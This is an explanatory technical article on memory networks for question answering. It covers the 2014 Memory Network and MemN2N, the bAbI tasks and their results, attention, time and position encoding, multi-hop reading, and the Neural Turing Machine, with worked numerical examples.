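# Memory networks for question answering and their limits on scope and arithmetic

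## The task: answering questions about a stored text

A memory network is a neural network that stores a text as a list of separate entries and searches that list to answer questions about the text. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), from Facebook's AI research laboratory, introduced the design to address a weakness of recurrent neural networks, a usual tool for text at the time. A recurrent network reads a passage word by word and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. It has trouble even repeating a sequence it has just read, and Weston and his colleagues argued that it could not keep the facts of a story apart. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) presented a version called MemN2N that needs much less supervision in training. Large language models have since become the usual tool for question answering, but memory networks are small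 enough for a reader to follow each step from stored line to answer, which makes their failures easier to trace.

Much of the early work used bAbI, a set of synthetic exercises that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated with a small simulated world. People in this world walk between rooms, pick things up and drop them, and a program writes out each action as a sentence. A story in the bAbI style runs like this:

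1. Sandra moved to the hallway.
2. John went to the kitchen.
3. John picked up the apple.
4. Sandra travelled to the garden.
5. John went to the bathroom.

Question: Where is the apple? Answer: bathroom. Supporting facts: 3 and 5.

No line mentions both the apple and the bathroom. Line 3 links the apple to John, and line 5 links John to the bathroom. The answer requires both lines, so they are the supporting facts, and the other lines are irrelevant to the question. Suppose the story continues with (6) John dropped the apple and (7) John returned to the kitchen. The answer is still the bathroom, but it now depends on lines 5 and 6, and a reader who only looks up John's latest location will wrongly answer "the kitchen".

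The bAbI data include the answer to every training question and the line numbers of the facts that support it. Training that uses the line numbers is called strong supervision, and training without them is called weak supervision.

### Words as vectors, and how training adjusts them

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to split the text into tokens that can be represented as numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or a part of a word. In stories this simple, one token per word is enough. Each token gets an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them.

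Memory networks compare two vectors using the inner product, which multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the results. For example, the inner product of (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 1) is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. A high value counts as a good match, for instance between a question and a stored sentence.

Softmax turns a list of such scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a score z_i in a list of scores,

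softmax(z_i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole list. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a list of six scores whose two highest entries are 3.2 and 1.2. Softmax gives these two 0.74 and 0.10, and the other four share what is left. The highest score takes most of the total but never all of it.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer: a probability of 0.70 costs 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 costs 1.2. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For every adjustable number w in the network, the training program works out the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if w grew slightly, and moves w the other way:

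new w = w − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a hiker in a canyon who keeps looking for the steepest way down to the river. Backpropagation finds the slopes by working back from the loss and multiplying the slopes of successive steps in the calculation, so a step with a slope of zero passes back a slope of zero to everything before it.

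### The 2014 Memory Network

Weston, Chopra and Bordes described their network as a memory plus four components. The input component (I) converts incoming text into the network's internal form. The generalization component (G) updates the memory. It is called generalization because the network could compress or revise old entries at this point, but the version the researchers built only writes each new sentence into the next empty memory slot. The output component (O) searches the memory for entries relevant to the question, and the response component (R) turns the result into an answer.

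Most of the work happens in O, which searches the slots up to twice. Write x for the question, m_i for the sentence in slot i, and s for a score that says how well two pieces of text match. Then the two searches are

o₁ = argmax_i s(x, m_i)

o₂ = argmax_i s([x, m_o₁], m_i)

where argmax returns the position of the highest score and the square brackets put two texts together. The score is an inner product. The network adds up the embeddings of the words on each side, ignoring their order, and multiplies the two sums. R works in the same way: it scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two retrieved sentences, and the top word is the answer.

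On the seven-line story, a well-trained network would pick "John dropped the apple" first, because the apple stayed where he dropped it. The question doesn't mention John, so the network can search for lines about him only after the first search has added his name to the comparison. Three lines say that John went somewhere, and the right one is the last before the drop, so the scores must also account for time. Weston and colleagues therefore added three yes/no features that record which of the sentences under comparison is older.

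The second search improved accuracy in tests set in a simulated world with four characters, three objects and five rooms. The models were trained on 3,000 questions. The hardest setting asked about both people and objects, which could have last been mentioned up to five steps back. There, the network with two searches answered 99.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 44.4% for the network with one search. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that retains information better than the plain kind, reached 29.0%.

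### Why a hard choice needs marked facts

Argmax selects the slot with the highest score and ignores the others. Suppose three slots score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.2, and the second holds the fact that matters. The network selects the first slot and answers wrongly. Raising the second score to 1.5 changes neither the selection nor the answer, so the loss stays the same. The slope is zero, so gradient descent does not raise the second score. The selection changes only where the top two scores tie, and there it jumps. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) states the general result that the derivative of such a choice is zero almost everywhere, which rules out learning by backpropagation.

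Softmax avoids this problem. It gives the three slots weights of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, and the same small increase raises the second weight to 0.34. Any answer computed from these weights also shifts slightly, and the slope shows which way to adjust the network. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) calls this function softargmax, which is arguably a better name because the function softens the choice of the largest score. MemN2N uses softmax where the 2014 network used a hard maximum.

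The 2014 network got round the obstacle by having the right choice supplied from outside. Since the training data marked the supporting facts, Weston and colleagues could train the scores directly, without passing any correction through the argmax. For a question x whose first supporting fact is m, every other sentence f adds a penalty of

max(0, γ − s(x, m) + s(x, f))

The penalty is zero once the right sentence outscores the wrong one by at least the margin γ, set to 0.1. A second penalty of the same form trains the second search, which is given the true first fact, and a third trains the choice of answer word. All three penalties depend on the scores, which change smoothly with the embeddings.

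This training requires someone to mark the facts that support each answer. A simulator can do so automatically, but most real collections of questions come only with answers, and the 2014 paper listed weak supervision as important future work. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the hard-choice network without the marks. They instead used a rule of thumb that the first sentence must share a word with the question, and the second must share one word with the first sentence and another with the answer. With 1,000 training questions, this version got 42.8% of bAbI's two-fact questions and 76.4% of its three-fact questions wrong. The network trained with marked facts made no errors on either.

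*Empirical Study on Deep Learning Models for QA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) examined how much of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant facts. It used a different model, a recurrent network with attention borrowed from machine translation. The model averaged 96.9% over the bAbI tasks when given only the supporting facts, and 72.3% when given whole stories with nothing marked. For most tasks, then, finding the facts is a large part of the difficulty. Positional reasoning is an exception. The model scored 64.2% with only the supporting facts and 64.6% with whole stories, so it had trouble combining the facts even when it didn't have to find them.

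### The bAbI tasks

There are 20 tasks, each meant to test one skill in isolation. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a typical task has four people, six places and three objects. Answers are a single word or a short list, so each is marked right or wrong. A person who can read the sentences could score 100%. Each task comes with 1,000 training questions, or 10,000 in a larger version, and 1,000 test questions.

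Six of the tasks test how well a network chains facts together and handles quantities. Weston and colleagues measured the accuracies below with 1,000 strongly supervised training questions per task, first for the 2014 network and then for their own extended version of it. The examples are new but in the same style.

| Task | Example | 2014 network | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | Where is the apple? | 100% | 100% |
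| Three supporting facts | Where was the apple before the bathroom? | 20% | 100% |
| Counting | How many things is John carrying? | 68% | 85% |
| Positional reasoning | The star is above the square. The circle is left of the square. Is the circle below the star? | 54% | 65% |
| Size reasoning | The cup fits in the box. The box fits in the trunk. Does the trunk fit in the cup? | 57% | 95% |
| Path finding | The garden is north of the hall. The office is east of the hall. How do you get from the garden to the office? | 0% | 36% |

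The figures for positional and size reasoning look better than they are because both tasks ask yes/no questions, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

The bAbI team expected several of the failures. The 2014 network adds up word embeddings, so it represents "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" identically. It searches its memory only twice, which is not enough for counting or for questions with three supporting facts. Because it answers in one word, it cannot return a list of objects or a route with several turns. The team did not expect the failures on yes/no questions, and later traced them to the scoring function, an inner product that cannot weigh question, fact and answer jointly.

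Their extended network searches until it selects a special "stop" entry, reads words in groups of up to three, and puts an extra nonlinear layer into the score. Average accuracy over the 20 tasks rose from 75% to 93%, but counting stayed below the pass mark. They remarked that the network could presumably count by adding up the times someone picks up an object and subtracting the times they drop one. The architecture has no component that does this arithmetic, so the network has to approximate it with word embeddings and matching scores. The network also failed positional reasoning and path finding, even with the larger training set, and they blamed the lack of a general search procedure.

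Weston and colleagues counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy or better, though they admitted the threshold was arbitrary. Later work kept it. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reports the two figures that became customary, the average error over all tasks and the number of failed tasks. The second figure is crude, since a model with 5.1% error on a task fails it and a model with 4.9% passes. The network in that paper passed all 20 tasks with 10,000 training questions each, and *MEMO* (2020) describes another that solves the full set.

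bAbI barely tests scope, because its sentences are short and, as the bAbI paper acknowledges, hardly nested. The scope of a statement is the part of a text or program within which it holds. In a C program, for example, the line `x = 12;` inside one branch of an `if` statement sets x only when the program takes that branch. Arithmetic means computing a value that no stored line contains, such as the 19 that follows from `x = 12;` and `y = x + 7;`.

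## How an end-to-end memory network writes to and reads from its memory

MemN2N first writes the story into memory, one slot per sentence, without using the question. It then compares the question with every slot and mixes the slots' contents, weighting each slot by how well it matches. The network usually does this three times before it chooses an answer word from the mixture.

### Writing

The network stores its word embeddings in a matrix called A, which has one column of d numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Sukhbaatar and colleagues worked with 177 words and set d to 20 when they trained a separate network for each bAbI task, so A held 20 × 177 = 3,540 adjustable numbers. To store a sentence, the network looks up the column for each word and adds the columns. If A(w) is the column for word w, and sentence i consists of the words w_1 to w_J, then

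m_i = A(w_1) + A(w_2) + … + A(w_J)

This is the sentence's address vector, the one the network will compare with the question. A second matrix of the same size, C, produces a content vector for the same sentence:

c_i = C(w_1) + C(w_2) + … + C(w_J)

Each memory slot in MemN2N holds two vectors, so the network can find a line by one feature and return another. "Where is John?" should match "John went to the bathroom" because of the word "John", and the match should then supply the word "bathroom". Training can make the embedding matrix A emphasise names and C emphasise places. With a single vector per line, the same numbers would have to be used for both matching and output.

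The network writes each sentence to memory once, in the order of the story. No component decides whether to store a sentence or in which slot, and later sentences don't change filled slots. The network discards sentences only by a fixed rule, which keeps the most recent 50. Some bAbI stories have as many as 320.

In the seven-line story about the apple, the slot for "John picked up the apple" does not change when "John dropped the apple" arrives. The memory then holds both statements, and nothing marks the older one as out of date, so the network has to determine that when it reads.

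### Reading

A third matrix, B, turns the question into a vector in the same way. This vector is the state, u:

u = B(q_1) + B(q_2) + … + B(q_n)

where q_1 to q_n are the words of the question. The read itself takes three lines:

p_i = softmax(u · m_i)

o = Σ_i p_i c_i

answer = softmax(W(o + u))

The first line scores each slot by the inner product of the state and the slot's address vector, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The second line multiplies each content vector by its slot's weight and adds the results. The third line adds the state to this sum and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which has one row for each possible answer word, to give each word a score. The last softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the network answers with the most probable word. For tasks whose answer is a list, Sukhbaatar and colleagues treated every possible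 combination as one more word.

The last line includes the state because the question narrows the possible answers. For instance, the word "where" can raise the scores of all places above those of people.

The loss depends on the probability of the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts A, B, C and W together. Gradients pass back from the answer through o and the attention weights to the word embeddings. The argmax in the 2014 network prevented this.

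Current language models, which are built on the transformer architecture, rely on the same read operation. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer's attention step as a key-value memory. The step scores each key by its inner product with a query vector, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The keys correspond to MemN2N's address vectors and the values to its content vectors.

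### A read worked by hand

Take a story of three lines and the question "Where is John?":

1. John went to the kitchen.
2. Sandra went to the hallway.
3. John went to the bathroom.

Let the vectors have three dimensions, with numbers chosen by hand to keep the arithmetic short. In A, "John" is (1, 0, 0), "Sandra" is (0, 1, 0) and every other word is zero. In C, "kitchen" is (0, 2, 0), "bathroom" is (0, 0, 2), "hallway" is (0, −2, −2) and every other word is zero. The question becomes u = (2, 0, 0). Adding up the words gives these slots:

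| Line | Address vector m | Content vector c | Score u · m |
|---|---|---|---|
| John went to the kitchen. | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Sandra went to the hallway. | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −2, −2) | 0 |
| John went to the bathroom. | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |

The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 15.78. Dividing by the total gives attention weights of 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468. The mixture is

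o = 0.468 × (0, 2, 0) + 0.063 × (0, −2, −2) + 0.468 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0.81, 0.81)

This vector lies midway between kitchen and bathroom and matches none of the stored contents. If the rows of W for the three rooms equal their content vectors, kitchen and bathroom both score 1.62, hallway scores −3.24, and softmax gives kitchen and bathroom a probability of about 0.50 each.

The network found both lines about John but could not tell which came later. Different values in A could give the two lines different addresses, since one contains "kitchen" and the other "bathroom", but the addresses still would not show which line came later, because a word has the same column in A wherever it appears in the story. The order of the slots doesn't help either. *Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015) points out that a content-based read returns the same vector if someone shuffles the memory,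 since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Sukhbaatar and colleagues label the memory vectors "unordered" in their slides on MemN2N. Vinyals and colleagues also note that storing each item with its position solves the problem. "I like cats" becomes the set {(I, 1), (like, 2), (cats, 3)}, which preserves the word order even if the set is shuffled.

### Time encoding

MemN2N does the same for the sentences of a story. It adds a learned vector to each address vector, and another to each content vector, according to the sentence's distance from the question:

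m_i = A(w_1) + … + A(w_J) + T_A(i)

c_i = C(w_1) + … + C(w_J) + T_C(i)

Here i counts backwards from the last sentence of the story, which has i = 1. T_A and T_C are matrices with one row for each distance, and training adjusts them along with the model's other parameters. The slides describe this as a special time word added to the sentence like any other word.

In the example, let T_A be (0.5, 0, 0) for the last sentence, (0.25, 0, 0) for the one before it and zero for the one before that, and leave T_C at zero. The bathroom line now has the address (1.5, 0, 0) and scores 3. Sandra's line has (0.25, 1, 0) and scores 0.5. The kitchen line still scores 2. The exponentials are 20.09, 1.65 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.690 for bathroom, 0.057 for hallway and 0.254 for kitchen. Then

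o = 0.254 × (0, 2, 0) + 0.057 × (0, −2, −2) + 0.690 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0.394, 1.266)

The rows of W turn this into scores of 0.79 for kitchen, 2.53 for bathroom and −3.32 for hallway. The network answers "bathroom" with probability 0.85.

The table below repeats the calculation with the same three sentences in other orders. No word embedding changes from row to row.

| Order of the story | Weight on kitchen line | Weight on hallway line | Weight on bathroom line | Answer |
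|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, hallway, bathroom | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.69 | bathroom 0.85, kitchen 0.15 |
| Bathroom, hallway, kitchen | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 | kitchen 0.85, bathroom 0.15 |
| Kitchen, bathroom, hallway | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | bathroom 0.70, kitchen 0.29 |
| Any order, no time encoding | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | bathroom 0.50, kitchen 0.50 |

Swapping the two lines about John changes the answer, as it should. Swapping the last two lines should change nothing, because Sandra's movements have no bearing on John's. The answer stays right, but its probability falls from 0.85 to 0.70, because the bathroom line is now one place further from the question and its lead over the kitchen line has shrunk from 1 to 0.5. The time vectors record how far back a sentence is, but the answer depends on which of two sentences is later. The network has to learn numbers that turn these distances into the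 right order for any story it may be given.

A trained network's attention weights look much like these. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show one answering "Where is John?" after a story in which John went to the bedroom and then travelled to the bathroom. On the first read, the network put 0.60 of its attention on the bathroom line and 0.37 on the bedroom line. On the second read, which starts from the updated state, it put 0.98 on the bathroom line.

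Training adds random empty memories to the stories, amounting to 10% of the sentences, to keep the network from relying on exact distances. An empty slot pushes the earlier sentences one step further back without adding any information. *End-To-End Memory Networks for Question Answering* (Khuc, 2016), a Python port of the released program, does this by leaving random gaps in the numbering, so that consecutive sentences might have the indices 1, 2, 4 and 5. A story of 25 sentences gets at most two gaps, and a story of ten or fewer gets none.

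With 1,000 training questions per task, the random gaps lowered the average error over the 20 bAbI tasks from 16.3% to 13.9%, and the error on questions with three supporting facts from 58.8% to 40.3%. Results vary between training runs. The MemN2N team cautions in the notes to its released code, *MemN2N babi matlab*, that performance varies a lot on some tasks, and for the paper it trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. Khuc's port, with the same settings, had an average error of 15.2%, against 13.8% for the original program. That difference is more than half as large as the random gaps' improvement in average error. The improvement on three-fact questions is much larger, and Khuc's error on them, 41.4%, is close to the published 40.3%.

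### Position encoding

Adding up word vectors also loses word order within a sentence, as it did in the 2014 network, so "garden north of hall" and "hall north of garden" get the same sum.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues fixed it by multiplying each word's vector by a set of weights before adding. The weights depend on the word's position j among the J words of the sentence, and on which of the d dimensions is involved. For dimension k the weight is

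l_kj = (1 − j/J) − (k/d)(1 − 2j/J)

The formula is easier to understand with t = j/J, the word's relative position in the sentence, and a = k/d, the relative position of the dimension in the vector. Then

l = (1 − t) − a(1 − 2t) = 1 − t − a + 2at = (1 − a)(1 − t) + a·t

The weight is a blend of 1 − t, which is large for early words, and t, which is large for late ones. The dimension determines the proportions. Where a is close to 0 the early words dominate, where a is close to 1 the late words do, and halfway between them every word counts the same. For four words and four dimensions the weights are:

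| | garden | north | of | hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dimension 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Dimension 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose the embedding of "garden" has a 2 in every dimension and the embedding of "hall" has a 1. In "garden north of hall", these two words add 2 × 0.625 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.5 to dimension 1 and 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 to dimension 4. In "hall north of garden", they add 1.125 and 2.25. Without the weights, they would add 3 to every dimension in both sentences. The weights give the sentences different vectors, so the network can learn to treat them differently.

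These weights are fixed, and only the embeddings change in training. The released program uses slightly different ones. In Khuc's port the weight is

1 + 4(k − (d+1)/2)(j − (J+1)/2)/(dJ)

which is about twice the published formula. The doubling makes little difference, since training can scale the embeddings to suit. The code also takes J from the longest sentence in the data rather than from the sentence at hand, so the last word of a short sentence gets a weight meant for the middle of a long one.

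Position encoding helped most where word order decides the answer. With 1,000 training questions per task, it cut the error from 32.0% to 3.8% on questions such as "What is north of the bedroom?", from 24.3% to 0.0% on basic deduction, and from 48.1% to 13.6% on size reasoning. On positional reasoning, the error rose from 45.4% to 50.1%, no better than guessing. Word order matters there too, but MemN2N evidently lacked something else the task needs. The cause may be the scoring function, which the bAbI team had blamed for the same failure in the 2014 network.

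### Learned writing in the Neural Turing Machine

A network can also learn where to write. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, the controller, to a memory that it can both read and change. The controller takes its input one step at a time. At each step it produces weights over the slots for reading, and another set of weights for writing. Its read is the same weighted average as MemN2N's. Its write changes every slot i in proportion to the slot's weight w(i):

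new M(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a

Here M(i) is the vector in slot i, e is an erase vector with entries between 0 and 1, and a is the vector to add. If one entry of a slot holds 0.8, and the matching entries of e and a are 1 and −0.6, a write with full weight replaces 0.8 with −0.6. A write with half weight leaves 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. A slot that gets zero weight keeps its contents. Both operations are smooth, so gradient descent can train them.

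The weights come from two kinds of addressing. Content addressing works much as it does in MemN2N. The controller produces a key, compares it with every slot and applies softmax. Location addressing moves the weights along the memory regardless of what the slots contain, for example one slot forward from their position at the last step. This blurs the weights a little. If the controller puts 0.8 on the intended shift and 0.1 on each neighbour, a weight that sat on one slot spreads over three. The network counters this by raising the weights to a power and rescaling them. Squaring turns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 into about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

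Graves and colleagues gave arithmetic as the reason for location addressing. A procedure that multiplies x by y has to work for any two values, so it should find the numbers by where they are stored, not by what they are. They concede that content addressing can do the same if each slot's content includes its location. MemN2N's time encoding supplies something like this, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues call it "a kind of address-based access".

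The Neural Turing Machine learned simple procedures from examples. Graves and colleagues trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, and it then copied sequences of 30 and 50 with few mistakes. On a sequence of 120 it repeated one vector, which shifted the rest by one place, whereas an LSTM failed at lengths just over 20. The read and write weights showed that the network wrote each vector to the next slot, returned to the start and read the slots in order. MemN2N writes each input to the next slot by a fixed rule instead of learning to do so.

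Overwriting lets a network update a running count in a single memory slot, which MemN2N cannot do. In another test the network saw 200 bits, in which the chance of a 1 depended on the previous five bits, and had to predict each next bit. Whenever the same five bits recurred, it read the same slot and then wrote to it. Graves and colleagues concluded that the slot held a running count of zeros and ones. The network predicted slightly better than an LSTM but never reached the best possible score. MemN2N would store each occurrence in a new slot and have to count them when it reads.

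A network that learns how to write to its memory is harder to train. Graves and colleagues published no code for the Neural Turing Machine, and *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) examined seven public attempts to rebuild it. For three of these, the developers reported that gradients sometimes became invalid numbers and training broke down. When Collier and Beel filled the memory with random starting values, as five of the seven programs did, the network failed to learn copying in the time allowed, but it learned reliably when every entry started at 0.000001. MemN2N avoids the difficulty because it has no writing policy to learn and no blurred writes to sharpen.

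Later work follows both approaches. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (Tang and Xie, 2026) describes the transformer as a memory that is written once and never erased, like MemN2N's. The Differentiable Neural Computer itself is the successor to the Neural Turing Machine, and the Recurrent Entity Network also updates its slots as it reads a story. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025), a review, finds that newer transformers with an added memory learn how to write to it. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) avoids learned erasing, arguing that a network could learn what to erase only from feedback that arrives much later. Its queries have a content part and a time part, a more explicit form of MemN2N's sum of words and distance.

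### Independent slots and averaged reads

Since MemN2N writes each sentence without consulting the others, a slot depends only on the sentence's own words and its distance from the question. Rewording line 2 of a story leaves the slots for lines 1 and 3 unchanged, and inserting a new line changes only the time vectors of the lines before it. In a transformer with several layers, by contrast, the vectors stored from the second layer on already contain information from other tokens. MemN2N has to compute any relation between two sentences, such as one cancelling the other, during the read. If the sentences are lines of a C program, `x = 12;` gets the same vectors inside an `if` block as outside it, at the same distance from the question.

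The read returns a weighted average. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each entry of o lies between the smallest and largest values that the slots hold in that dimension. Two slots with the same content and equal scores return the same result as one of them alone, and the average does not show how many slots contributed.

The average also becomes harder to focus as the memory grows. Suppose one slot scores 3 and all the others score 0. Among three slots, it gets a weight of 20.1/22.1 = 0.91. Among 50 slots, MemN2N's limit, it gets 20.1/69.1 = 0.29, and the other 49 share the remaining 0.71. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds a fixed number δ, no slot among n can get a weight above exp(δ)/n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as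 n grows. They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused cleanly on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

A trained network can resist this by learning larger scores, so that the gap between them is large enough for its training stories, but the gap may be too small for a longer story. Sukhbaatar and colleagues expected that smooth reads might not scale well to larger memories.

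## Hops: how repeated reading chains facts together

Like the 2014 network, MemN2N needs more than one search to answer a question that depends on two lines. In a single read for "Where is the milk?", the line "John moved to the hallway" gets the same score whether John or Sandra is carrying the milk. MemN2N therefore adds the result of each read to the state and reads the whole memory again with the new state:

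u(k+1) = u(k) + o(k)

Here u(1) is the encoded question, and o(k) is the mixture of content vectors that read number k returns. One read plus the update that follows it is a hop. After the last hop, K, the network answers from the state:

answer = softmax(W u(K+1))

With one hop (K = 1), the formula reduces to the single-read version, softmax(W(o + u)). Each hop adds what it reads to the state, so the state still includes the question. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used three hops except when testing the effect of the number of hops.

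### A traced question

They printed the attention weights of a trained network for "Where is the milk?", hop by hop. The figure shows five lines of the story:

1. John dropped the milk.
2. John took the milk there.
3. Sandra went back to the bathroom.
4. John moved to the hallway.
5. Mary went back to the bedroom.

Lines 2 and 4 are the supporting facts. Each hop spread its weight over the lines as follows:

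| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hop 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hop 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The network correctly answers "hallway". The first hop goes to the later of the two lines about the milk. The third goes to John's move rather than Mary's, although hers is the most recent. The printed weights for the first hop add to 0.94, so the rest presumably fell on earlier lines that the figure leaves out.

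Oddly, the second hop returns to the line the network has just read, with a weight of 1.00. The way the hops share their embedding matrices likely explains this.

### Weight sharing

If every hop had its own A and C, a three-hop network would have three of each, plus B for the question and W for the answer, for a total of eight matrices. With 177 words and 20 dimensions, that makes 28,320 adjustable numbers, not counting the time vectors. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this number.

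Under adjacent sharing, their default, the C of one hop serves as the A of the next. The first A also encodes the question, and the last C also supplies the rows of W. Three hops then need four matrices, or 14,160 numbers. The vector that one hop returns for a line is therefore the vector that the next hop uses as that line's address. Suppose the first hop puts nearly all its weight on slot j. The state becomes roughly u(1) + c_j, and slot i's score in the second hop is

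u(1) · c_i + c_j · c_i

For the slot just read, the second term is c_j · c_j, the vector's squared length. Few other lines match c_j as well as it matches itself, so the network tends to read the same line again unless training has given another line a stronger match.

A small example with numbers chosen by hand, leaving out time and position encoding, shows the effect. The story is "John took the milk", "Sandra went to the bathroom", "John moved to the hallway". Let "milk" be (2, 0, 0) in the first A, with every other word zero. The first hop then scores the lines 4, 0 and 0, and the milk line gets a weight of 0.965. Let "John" be (0, 2, 0) and "Sandra" (0, 0, 2) in the first C, with every other word zero. In the second hop, the two lines about John tie at 0.49 each, so the weights don't separate the line already read from the line needed next. Now let "moved" and "went" be (0, 1, 0) in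 the same matrix. The second hop gives the milk line 0.117, Sandra's line 0.017 and John's move 0.866. The network needed an embedding for "moved" that draws the second read towards lines about movement. In the traced example, the trained network seems to have managed this only on the third hop.

Layer-wise sharing uses the same A and the same C in every hop and adds a learned matrix H to the update:

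u(k+1) = H u(k) + o(k)

This makes MemN2N a recurrent network, which applies the same transformation at every step. An ordinary recurrent network takes in the next word at each step, while MemN2N takes in the result of the next read. It takes three steps whether the story has five sentences or 50, so the state does not have to carry a fact across the length of the story. The number of matrices also stays the same however many hops the network makes.

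When one network learned all 20 bAbI tasks together from 1,000 questions each, layer-wise sharing had an average error of 15.2%, against 13.3% for adjacent sharing. The gap comes from one task, basic induction, which asks questions such as "What color is Greg?" after "Greg is a frog", "Brian is a frog" and "Brian is yellow". Layer-wise sharing got 51.0% of these wrong and adjacent sharing 3.5%. On the other 19 tasks, the layer-wise network had a slightly lower average error, 13.3% against 13.9%. All three layer-wise networks that Sukhbaatar and colleagues report missed about half of the induction questions.

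The trace for Greg suggests why. A network with adjacent sharing put 0.76 of its attention on "Greg is a frog" in the first hop, 0.98 on "Brian is a frog" in the second and 1.00 on "Brian is yellow" in the third. It has to match a name, then an animal, then another name. Adjacent sharing allows a different embedding matrix A for each match, while layer-wise sharing uses the same A for all three.

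### What extra hops buy

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained joint networks that differed only in the number of hops. These are the percentages of wrong answers on some of the tasks, again with 1,000 training questions each:

| Task | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two supporting facts | 62.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Three supporting facts | 76.9 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
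| Basic deduction | 46.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Basic induction | 47.4 | 51.3 | 3.5 |
| Counting | 15.9 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| Positional reasoning | 44.4 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| Path finding | 90.7 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 25.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second hop, which cuts the error on two-fact questions by three quarters and on three-fact questions by more than half. The third hop barely changes either error rate, and the small increase in error on three-fact questions means little because results vary so much between training runs. Induction is the exception, since it fails with two hops and works with three. Counting questions have the lowest error with one hop.

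More hops also helped when Sukhbaatar and colleagues had the network predict the next word of ordinary text, with one earlier word in each memory slot. Going from two hops to seven lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 121 to 114 on the Penn Treebank corpus and from 187 to 147 on the Wikipedia-based Text8.

The designer fixes the number of hops before training, so it need not match the number of facts a question requires. MemN2N reads three times for every question. "Where is John?" has one supporting fact, and in its trace all three hops put most of their weight on the same line. A question with three facts does not need three hops either, because a read is a weighted average and one hop can collect several lines at once. The two-hop network answered 68% of the three-fact questions correctly.

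bAbI's simulator records how many supporting facts each question has, but the number of reasoning steps is less clearly defined. For example, the question "Does the suitcase fit in the chocolate?" comes with the facts that the suitcase is bigger than the chest and the chest is bigger than the chocolate. MemN2N read the first fact on hop 2, with a weight of 0.88, and the second on hop 3, with a weight of 0.90. Somebody working it out on paper would also have to combine the two comparisons and then turn "bigger than" into "does not fit in". No line states either of those steps, and MemN2N has no hop for them, so the embeddings and the answer matrix have to perform them.

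This may be why path finding stays at about 90% error however many times the network reads. Its questions have only two supporting facts, but the network must reverse directions and put them in order. Another hop helps when the network is missing a line, but much less when it has the lines and cannot combine them.

### Gated hops

The plain update adds whatever the read returns, even on a hop the question didn't need. Liu and Perez (2016), in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks*, let the network decide how much of each read to accept. At every hop it computes a gate T, a vector with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state:

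T = σ(W_T u(k) + b_T)

u(k+1) = o(k) × T + u(k) × (1 − T)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, W_T and b_T are learned, and the multiplications are entry by entry. Suppose an entry of the state holds 2 and the read returns 5. Plain addition gives 7. A gate near 0 gives about 2, a gate near 1 gives about 5, and a gate of 0.5 gives 3.5. Since T depends only on the state before the read, the result of that read cannot affect the gate.

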